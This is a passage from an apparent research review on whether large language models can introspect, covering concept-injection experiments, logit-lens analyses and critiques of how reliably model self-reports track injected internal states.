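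Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that seem harder to guess. They gave models questions with a false statement attached, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", and let them reason before answering. To measure how strongly a model represented each city as it reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activations for "x". They then checked whether the text that followed mentioned the city. They averaged the results over the reasoning and labelled each score low, medium or high.

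The models then received 30 questions with these labels and had to predict the labels for other questions. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Singh and colleagues compared the models with classifiers that used only the embeddings of two names (the subject of the question and the false answer).

| Label to predict | The model | Classifier that saw only two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
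| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifiers did at least as well without the information that the question contained a false statement. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common the names are. The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, because they learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30.

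These controls show that success on the two tasks doesn't require access to activations. They don't show that the models lack access, because a model might be able to read only meaningful directions. A report can also be useful to an investigator even if a classifier is just as accurate. Suppose a model and a classifier each predict 70% of a set of yes-or-no labels correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, so an investigator with both predictions knows more than one with either alone. To show that the report adds nothing, researchers would have to show that both predictions together are no more informative about the labels than the classifier's alone.

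Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have two results that the classifiers do not fully explain. In the first, Llama and Gemma each predicted their own labels better than the other's on 356 cases in which their scores differed. But the researchers had selected cases in which Gemma's score was strong and Llama's was weak. If Gemma simply tended to give more extreme labels than Llama, each model would predict itself better even without any access to its own internal states.

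The other result is stronger. When the researchers added a representation of the false answer to Gemma's activations and left the text unchanged, the share of questions on which Gemma predicted a "high" label for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Across both models, this kind of addition moved the predicted label an average of 0.52 points in the expected direction on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated representation.

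The predictions therefore depended on the content of the activations, so the model was not inferring them from the text alone. Singh and colleagues object that a representation of New York would affect any calculation involving New York, whether or not the model was monitoring itself, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this possibility. The objection bears on whether the model has a metacognitive representation, but not on whether its predictions are grounded in its activations. The result is also limited as evidence about later accounts, because the labels described reasoning from a separate run. The model was predicting how strongly it would represent the answer, not reporting how strongly it had.

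### Recent models and less favourable results

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested recent models without training them to predict their own behavior. The models had to predict a particular word of their reply, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma once they had reasoned about it. They also had to identify which of five wordings of a question had produced a given reply, and to guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of the same model. They were not allowed to write out reasoning for their predictions.

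Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if models had no real advantage in predicting themselves. But the observers had no training on the model they were predicting, so they knew less about it than Binder and colleagues' observers did. They also weren't near-copies of it. Two copies of a model probably associate the same clues with the same word, which would help one predict the other. The result rules out knowledge shared by all the models as the explanation for the advantage, but it doesn't rule out recomputation. The models also had no earlier run of the predicted reply to read.

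Naphade and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's predictions in the ethical dilemmas with the answers it gave immediately. The predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning, which they take as proof that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reasoned choices $p$ and the predictions $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

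This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less certain. Suppose that after reasoning, a model chooses one side 60% of the time, but its immediate answers favour that side 99% of the time. The divergence is about 1.2. Predicting 50% for each side reduces it to 0.02 and requires no self-knowledge. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the prompt. They suggest that this leads the model to analyse the dilemma more broadly. That would mean it thinks harder about the question, but not necessarily about itself.

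Other experiments from 2026 found no advantage for the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts to find the causes of unexpected behaviour, and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits. Each model was trained on both models' behaviour, and each predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also had Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behaviour. It found no consistent advantage for self-explanation, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared 12 models' self-descriptions with predictions from an outside view on nine benchmarks, and described the self-descriptions as generic.

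The results may differ from Binder and colleagues' because the models had to predict different things. Recomputing the answer works well when a model only has to predict the second letter of a one-word answer. A model would have to work out two answers and compare them to say whether removing a sentence would change its answer. It would have to do this for many situations to describe its general tendencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

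### An observer who can read activations

The observers so far all worked from text, or from numbers that depend only on the text, so they can only guess when the text contains no clue. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and then asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, whereas an observer with only the text would be right one time in nine (11.1%).

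The model could not have inferred the alteration from the text or found it through a fresh computation from the words alone, so it must have used some trace of the altered activations. However, a probe that read the activation at the point where the model answered was right 99.1% of the time. An investigator with only the transcript would learn a great deal from the model's answer, but one with access to the activations could do better without asking the model.

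Rubin and colleagues also tested versions of the model saved earlier in training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model was still guessing. Information about the alteration had reached the place where the model gave its answer, but the answer did not reflect it. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state has left no trace.

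Even when the network's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. Attention carries some trace of a large alteration forward whether or not the network has learned to use it. The alterations were four times the size of a typical activation, and the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made them at layer 6 instead of the first layer. To succeed, the model may have needed to learn only a simple link between a conspicuous trace and a sentence's number.

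## Planting a concept in a model and asking whether it notices

When Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo which of nine sentences they had altered, the model could assume there was one and only had to pick it. Asking whether anything was altered at all is a harder test, because a model that always says yes will be wrong on every trial without an alteration. Lindsey asked Claude models this in 2025 after planting a concept such as "bread" in their activations. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls this method, concept injection, "targeted digital neurosurgery". Because the experimenter knows which concept was planted, they can check the model's report against it.

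### How to plant "bread"

Lindsey first needed a vector for each concept. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation at one layer, at the last position before the reply. He then did the same for 100 other words, from "desks" to "enigmas", and subtracted their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}}=h_{\text{bread}}-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}h_i$$

Here $h_{\text{bread}}$ is the activation for "bread", and $h_i$ is that for the $i$th of the other words. The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common, such as someone asking for information and expecting a reply. Most of what remains should concern bread, but Lindsey warns that the vectors may also carry other meanings for the model. He recorded the activation just as the model was about to talk about bread, so the vector may well include an inclination to talk about it.

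In the test conversation, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The model replies "Ok." The user then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From the line break before this question onwards, Lindsey adds the vector to the activation $h$ at every position, in the same layer he took it from:

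$$h'=h+\alpha\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

He set the injection strength, $\alpha$, to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The user's words are the same with or without an injection.

The injection continues throughout the model's reply, so the model is reporting on a state that is still present. A later account must be based on whatever remains of a state that has ended. Success on this task can show that a report depends on an internal state that is not evident from the text.

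Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the first 100 tokens of each reply. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, and the model had to claim a detection before or while naming the right word. "I notice an injected thought about bread" would pass. If the model denied any injection, mentioned bread, and then concluded that bread must be the injected thought, the reply would fail, because the model could have inferred this from its own words. The grader also failed any reply in which the model denied having thoughts, so a model trained to make such denials would score badly however well it could detect injections.

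### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best settings. For Opus 4.1, these were a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2 or 4. The other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought.

When Lindsey injected concepts at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after mentioning the concept. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success in every category he tried, including countries and famous people.

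The absence of false positives depended on how Anthropic had trained the models. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, fairly often claimed to detect a concept when none had been planted, and none of them named planted concepts more often than it gave these false positives. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests also had many false positives. When the version of Opus 4 trained this way gave a false positive, it most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant".

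An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to anything, or less confident in answering no. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the model gets tired. The models did not say yes more often than usual.

Alternatively, the vector may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to have a thought about bread may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the question to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up bread without claiming to detect a thought, but Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

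Random vectors, which stand for no chosen concept, had less effect. The model noticed none of them until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. Nobody knows what a random direction represents in the model, so nobody can check whether these words are right. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, although it may have detected that something was there.

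The same caution applies to much of what the models wrote about real concepts. Lindsey made one vector by comparing text in capital letters with a control text. Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and called it "overly intense". The experiment supports the model's claim to have detected an injected thought and its description of the topic, but the rest may be embellishment prompted by the talk of injected thoughts. In other examples, the model claimed to have an emotional reaction to the injection. As *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out, better evidence of introspection would give people more reason to rely on a system's testimony about what it feels. Lindsey's results do not support relying on the model's reports of emotion, because he had no independent measure of the feelings it described.

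### How much a claimed detection is worth

With these figures, a claimed detection raises the odds that Lindsey planted a concept by a factor of at least 6.7, while the lack of a claim multiplies them by about 0.8. The 6.7 is the 20% success rate divided by a false positive rate of 3%, the highest rate plausible given the 100 control trials. If the true rate is $f$, the probability of no false positives in 100 trials is $(1-f)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 3%.

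The 20% is uncertain because Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and ten successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results also tends to overstate its true rate. If the true rate were 11%, the ratio for a claim would be 3.7. But a false alarm would rarely name the word an investigator had in mind, so a claim that names the right word is stronger evidence than these figures suggest.

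A ratio of 6.7 is useful when injections are common, as in an experiment where half the trials contain one. But if only one conversation in 1,000 contains a strong foreign concept, a claimed detection would raise the probability that one is present from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the probability would rise to 17%, but a hundred control trials are too few to distinguish that rate from the one behind the 6.7 ratio.

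Ordinary self-reports would have different ratios. Lindsey's prompt told the model about injected thoughts, and results were much weaker without that information. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. A yes was therefore 2.1 times as likely with an injection, which would raise a 50% probability of an injection to 68%. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model was aware of the planted concept.

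A planted "bread" is also unrelated to the conversation. Lindsey thinks the model may detect it through a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. The "Texas" representation that leads the model from Dallas to Austin is expected in context, so such a mechanism would not respond to it.

Lindsey also searched for the strength and layer at which to plant the concept. Even in his own experiments, a different layer worked best when he planted concepts to make a model accept a prefilled word as its own. An investigator who asks a model about an ordinary answer cannot tune the strength of the state being asked about.

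### Noticing something without knowing what

The output "I detect a thought about bread" contains two claims, that a thought is present and that it is about bread, and different processes may produce them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models and scored the two claims separately. They counted a detection whenever a model reported one, even if it named the wrong concept.

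| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a detection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. By the same calculation as before, Qwen's false positive rate could be as high as 9.5%.

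"Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so that guess was wrong every time. It seems to be a default, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. The wrong guesses were also more concrete and more positive than the planted concepts, even when Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple". If the models had partly recognised the planted concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts, as when someone who half-remembers "bread" says "cake", but Lederman and Mahowald found no such connection. They conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is.

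On this view, the correct names come from the continuing injection, which makes the model more likely to talk about the planted concept. An experiment tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the user's question. Qwen claimed detections about as often as before, but it mentioned the planted concept much less when the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Correct names also came later than wrong ones. A wrong guess typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while a correct one took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for those at layer 35. The model apparently falls back on "apple" unless the injection has had time to push it towards something else.

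Lederman and Mahowald also made the models appear to have replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question. This prefilled word caused no false positives when they injected nothing. When they injected the matching concept, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect an injection. In Qwen, the largest improvement in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and the largest in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. The models seem to have used the visible word as a clue to the planted concept.

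One result fits the theory less well. For injections between layers 20 and 40, stopping the injection before the reply did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some trace of the concept must have lasted into the reply after the injection stopped. Lederman and Mahowald accept that such traces persist, but argue that they can affect what a model says without the model recognising them as planted.

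Lederman and Mahowald point out that the pattern resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. In Maier's experiment, people knew that an idea had come to them but gave a wrong account of its source. Because detecting an injection is different from naming the concept, the two parts of a report deserve different weights. Qwen's claim that something is there is good evidence of an injection, but the answer "apple" is almost no evidence of which concept was injected. A rarer word such as "dirigible" would be much stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to produce it by default. That holds even if the injection simply pushed the word into the reply, since the word would still depend on the planted concept.

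### When an injection makes "yes" more likely

Lindsey's 20 questions had nothing to do with planted thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions closer to the original one, again with injections. At many layers, Qwen claimed as often that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, which suggests that the prompt and the injection together encourage a yes. At other layers, it said yes more often about itself. But even at one of these layers, with a strong injection, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

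These rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same layers, so Lederman and Mahowald think a genuine effect remains. But their result means that part of the detection rate at other layers, and possibly at these, reflects a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

Agastya Sridharan argues in *Introspection or entropy?* that the general effect may explain the whole result in open models. The argument uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" is

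$$d=\ln\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}$$

As an invented example, suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4 on every question. If $d$ starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of yes rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still almost never says yes. If $d$ starts at −3 for the detection question, the same shift raises the probability from 5% to 73%. Someone who counts only the answers will see a large effect on the detection question and none on the other. Lindsey's check with 20 unrelated questions counted answers, so it could have missed such a shift.

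Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families. The test score was the shift on the detection question minus the shift on unrelated factual questions:

$$\text{score}=\left(d_{\text{injected}}-d_{\text{normal}}\right)_{\text{detection}}-\left(d_{\text{injected}}-d_{\text{normal}}\right)_{\text{factual}}$$

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average score was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16, so the injection shifted answers to both kinds of question by about the same amount on average.

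Scores varied widely around the average. A small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 4.14 and a small Llama model scored 3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. With this much variation, 14 models are too few to estimate the average for open models in general to within 0.15, even though the interval suggests that precision. The small Qwen and Llama models may have responded specifically to the detection question, and OLMo's negative score is not evidence against this.

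Sridharan attributes the shifts to a loss of confidence. Injections tended to move $d$ towards zero, making both firm yes and firm no answers less firm. To test this explanation, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial without an injection. Several models became less sure that the Earth is round, which a general preference for answering yes cannot explain. The results for the reversed detection question were mixed. An injection made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that there had been none.

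If this explanation is right, it also makes the score harder to interpret. A question that starts with a firmer no has further to move, so "Is the Earth flat?" could shift more than the detection question for that reason alone, and a model that did detect injections could score close to zero. Sridharan found that a question's starting point largely predicted its shift, which is more convincing evidence for a loss of confidence than the average score is.

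Another of Sridharan's tests asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans when the injected vector was either "oceans" or a distant concept such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concept matched. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect that something is odd without detecting its content.

The evidence for detection is stronger when a model cannot answer the question by saying yes. On yes-or-no questions, a general shift towards yes can account for all of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection. Yet the same model can identify which of ten sentences received an injection up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%), and which of two injections was stronger 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Like Rubin and colleagues' result with nine sentences, this shows that information about an injection reaches the answer, even when a yes-or-no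 question is a poor way to measure it.

Evidence also suggests that models can detect injections that their answers don't report. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to examine trials in which models answered no when asked about an injection. This method applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer favours. In the middle layers, the ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reduced it. An injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the increase. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar signal in a Qwen model, which also weakened in the final layers.

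In a comment under *Introspection or entropy?*, one of Pearson-Vogel's team told Sridharan that much of the lost confidence comes from injecting while the model answers, which adds noise to every word it writes. The commenter also accepted that a continuing injection could make the model name the concept without any introspection. In their own experiment, the team switches the injection off before the model answers, so a correct name has to come from what the model has stored, not from the injection acting directly on the reply. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that their model struggles to name the concept unaided but can pick it out when given support. Lederman and Mahowald's objection still applies, since a stored trace could favour the right option on a list without the model representing it as a planted thought.

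A general tendency to say yes under injection is a greater problem for claims about introspection than for the likelihood ratio. If a model says yes to the detection question only when someone has disturbed its activations, a yes is evidence of a disturbance, even if the same disturbance would make the model say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether it has hands. But the ratio may not hold in other settings. If a yes reflects lost confidence, a confusing question or an unfamiliar subject could also produce one, and Lindsey's control trials included neither.

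### Suggesting the concept in words

Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues tested whether something other than an injection could produce the same reports. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. This may put the model into an unusual state, but the experimenter adds nothing to its activations.

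In one version of the experiment, the model could report either an injected thought or no injection. On the original two kinds of trial, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much like Claude, making very few false positives and detecting a fair number of injections. If this test measured introspection, Llama's detection rate would make it substantially better at introspection than Lindsey's Claude models. But both models also frequently reported an injected thought when the concept came only from the prompt.

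The models had no better option in that version, since "no injection" would have been an odd way to describe an obsession. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still did little better than chance and chose the injection answer too often. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B mostly answered that nothing had happened, so its failure isn't evidence about what the other models were detecting.

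The models' sensitivity to wording complicates the comparison. Singh and colleagues tried two versions of each prompt and concentrated on the one that came closest to reproducing Lindsey's result. When given three options, the models failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation with every wording that had worked for two options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

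This mistake matters less than it seems to if the question is what the model represented. A model told that it is obsessed with bread probably does represent bread strongly, so its report of a thought about bread may be right about the content and wrong about where the thought came from. Singh and colleagues note that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their source. People make a similar mistake when they remember a fact but not who told them.

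The mistake does affect how an investigator should use the report. If a model claims an injected thought equally often after an injection and after a suggestive prompt, the claim doesn't help the investigator tell which one occurred. An investigator with the transcript can see an instruction to be obsessed with bread and allow for it. The influence of a long conversation that gradually steered the model towards a subject would be harder to spot.

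### How far the results hold across models

Lederman and Mahowald report reproducing Lindsey's result on two models, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a failure to reproduce it on one of them. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Llama's detection rate fell from 31.7% at its best layer to 4.3% at its worst, and its rate of naming the right concept fell from 12.9% to 0.7%. They also kept only the injection strengths that produced enough coherent replies and detections. A researcher who chose other settings, or who required a correct name as Lindsey did, could therefore find very little evidence of the effect.

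Prompts also affect how often a model reports an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model became much more likely to report one when given a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. According to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, mechanistically wrong, vague and even poetic texts about resonance and echoes had similar effects. The model was therefore unlikely to be using the document as instructions for examining itself. It may have become more willing to express a signal it already had. Willingness alone would have raised false reports as much as true ones, but in the original experiment false reports did not rise as much.

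In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the main experiments on a wide range of models. He had earlier inspired one of Lindsey's control experiments, for which Lindsey thanked him. Shiller examined how models' trained denials of having mental states affect their answers, and how much of the evidence he could explain without assuming introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent access and generally undermine the case for introspection.

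That conclusion rests partly on Shiller's assumption that nobody should take for granted that current training methods are likely to produce introspection in language models. Someone who thinks training would often produce it could accept all his results and draw a milder conclusion, because showing that a simpler process could produce a report does not show that it did. The signals in the middle layers and the correct choices made after an injection has stopped are also harder to explain by a preference for answering yes or a loss of confidence.

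He allows that the strongest Claude models may be different, but outsiders cannot inject anything into them. He therefore thinks researchers with special access should show that their models differ from the open ones. Anthropic could do much of this with existing experiments. Its researchers could tell Claude that it is obsessed with bread and offer it Singh and colleagues' three answers. They could also publish the logits for Lindsey's 20 unrelated questions alongside those for the detection question, and repeat the main test with the injection switched off before Claude writes its first word.

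## Changing an earlier state and asking about it later

In Lindsey's main test, the injection continues while the model answers. To test a later self-report, an experimenter has to alter a state and end the intervention before asking about it. The altered state can still affect the answer through the keys and values that the model stored at the time.

### Owning a word that someone else wrote

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked what word came to mind. He prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident, which was correct because they had not chosen the word.

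He then ran the same conversation but injected the "bread" vector over the sentence, before the prefilled word. The models now claimed more often that they had meant to say "bread".

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. He also ran control trials with no injection and with the vector of a different word. He measured the effect by comparing the matching vector with whichever control made the models disown the word less often, so a disturbance that made a model accept any word would not have counted.

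Injecting the matching vector over the follow-up question, after the prefilled word, did not have a similar effect, so having "bread" active while the model considers its answer is not enough. Lindsey also checked how well the models could copy the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle. It was not effective at the layer two-thirds of the way through, where the model was best at noticing injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed some. As in the main test, these results are for each model's best layer and strength.

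The experiment shows that a model's answer about an earlier word can depend on a state from before that word. Both versions of the conversation have the same transcript, so neither inference from the text nor recomputation from the words alone can explain the difference in the model's answers.

It is less clear what the model gets from that state. Lindsey suggests that the model stores a prediction of what it is about to say, in effect an intention, and that attention heads compare the prediction with the word that appears. But he injected the vector over the sentence itself, which may have made the sentence seem related to bread. The model could then judge afresh that "bread" was a natural response. Its answer would still depend on the altered state, but it would not be recalling an intention. Injecting only at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts its first word,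 would help separate these possibilities.

The experiment also shows that a grounded claim can come with an invented reason. When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word, it explained why the word had come to mind. It gave one explanation confidently, but in the "bread" example its reason was so bizarre that it backed away from it. The word had come to mind because Lindsey had put it there, and he had paired words with sentences at random, so no connection between the two could be the real reason. In the choice-blindness experiments, by contrast, researchers could identify only some of the reasons as false.

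These reasons come from a few examples. For the 50 pairs, Lindsey sampled at most 20 tokens of each reply and counted only whether the model disowned the word, so the experiment doesn't show how often models invent a reason.

In such a reply, the claim "I meant to say it" is false about who wrote the word, but it is evidence of what the model represented before the word appeared. The explanation that follows should be weighed differently, because it is evidence of what the model finds plausible.

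### Naming a thought and copying the sentence

An injected concept might act like a hallucinated word, so that the model reports "bread" as if it had read the word in the text. Lindsey tested this by injecting a vector over a sentence and asking the model either what word it thought about when it read the sentence or to repeat the sentence.

Another model judged the first answer by choosing which of ten words it was most related to, so a random answer would succeed about 10% of the time. The second answer succeeded only if it contained the exact sentence. Every Claude model did far better than chance on both, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was again two-thirds of the way through the model.

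A model can therefore have both the sentence and the planted concept available at the same positions, and the question determines which one it reports. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since earlier layers may hold the words and later layers more abstract content, with different attention heads retrieving each. He also found that the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately, so he treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

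The injection had ended before the model replied, so a correct word is evidence of an earlier state. But the model could give that word without recognising the state as a thought. The stored "bread" could make "bread" the most likely answer to a request for any word that comes to mind.

### A signal that the written answer omits

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the injection from the question more strictly, since the injected concepts could affect the answer only through the cache. They injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model, started its later reply with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

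By default, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection, even though the prompt included a statement that there had been one. The document on how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of a yes from 0.3% to 39.9% when there had been an injection, and raised the false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The injection left a trace inside the model despite the denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate the probability of each answer at each layer. A difference between injected and normal runs appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest three explanations for the denial, none of which they tested: training may have taught the model to deny such abilities,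 its training text may contain few claims of having them, or it may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar.

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's unfinished processing as if it were the final layer's output, so a "yes" there is not necessarily a suppressed belief.

The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points for questions with an obvious answer, and by up to 25.8 points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, the change was larger for these often-missed questions than for the question about injection, so part of the effect on that question may be a general influence on uncertain answers. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect.

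If planting a concept had only a general influence on the model, the model's answers would not reveal which concept was planted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from layer 62. They measured in bits how much the choices revealed about the planted concept. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits. The explanatory document raised the information from 0.61 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine options to about six, to 1.05 bits, or about four options. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, or about three options.

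The average hides large differences between concepts. With the explanatory document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the planted concept, but an average of 43% over all nine concepts. For "love", the figures were 38.9% and 4.8%. If all nine concepts are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{love planted}\mid\text{model picks love})=\frac{0.389\times\tfrac19}{0.048}\approx 0.9$$

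The same calculation gives only 0.26 for "programming". The model almost never misses "programming", but it picks that answer so often that the choice is weak evidence.

Prompts had just as much influence on detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarised it by a balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})\right]$$

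Accuracy was 69.6% with the explanatory document. It rose to 84% when the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the prompt with meaningless Latin. A model could answer the vaguer question by noticing that a concept was prominent, without detecting that anyone had interfered.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the document had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the document, mostly because the model then answered yes on 97% of trials without an injection. These figures imply that it answered yes on only about 73% of trials with an injection, so a yes after reading the document would be slight evidence against one. A prompt that makes one model's reports informative may not do the same for another model.

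### Whether something changed, and where

Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce such a report. Their prompt lists ten words with labels, and they inject a concept vector at one of the words or at none. The model must answer with the label of the altered word or with "none", and only its first token counts. They varied the labels, using digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled.

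| Labels | Qwen3-4B, altered / unaltered | Llama 3.1 8B, altered / unaltered | Gemma 3 12B, altered / unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, in order | 48.3 / 96.7 | 71.6 / 70.0 | 84.2 / 93.3 |
| Letters, in order | 62.1 / 93.3 | 45.8 / 96.7 | 70.5 / 100 |
| Words, in order | 65.3 / 90.0 | 55.5 / 93.3 | 82.1 / 96.7 |
| Digits, shuffled | 44.5 / 90.0 | 35.7 / 13.3 | 62.4 / 90.0 |
| Letters, shuffled | 49.2 / 93.3 | 30.1 / 76.7 | 57.6 / 96.7 |
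| Words, shuffled | 57.5 / 73.3 | 27.2 / 26.7 | 39.0 / 50.0 |

The first number in each cell is the percentage of altered trials on which the model gave the right label. The second is the percentage of unaltered trials on which it answered "none". With digits in order, Gemma did well on both. With shuffled digits, Llama reported a change on 26 of the 30 unaltered prompts, so its saying that something had changed was very little evidence that it had. But when there was a change, it gave the right label 35.7% of the time, more than three times as often as a random choice among the ten labels would.

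These results come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and the additions were three to six times the size of the original activation. They also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible by replacing some heads' outputs with those from a run with or without an injection. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, helped pick out the position. In another test, they gave the gate heads outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position of the injection used for the router heads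 on 38 to 40% of trials, and the position of the one used for the gate heads on 3 to 5%.

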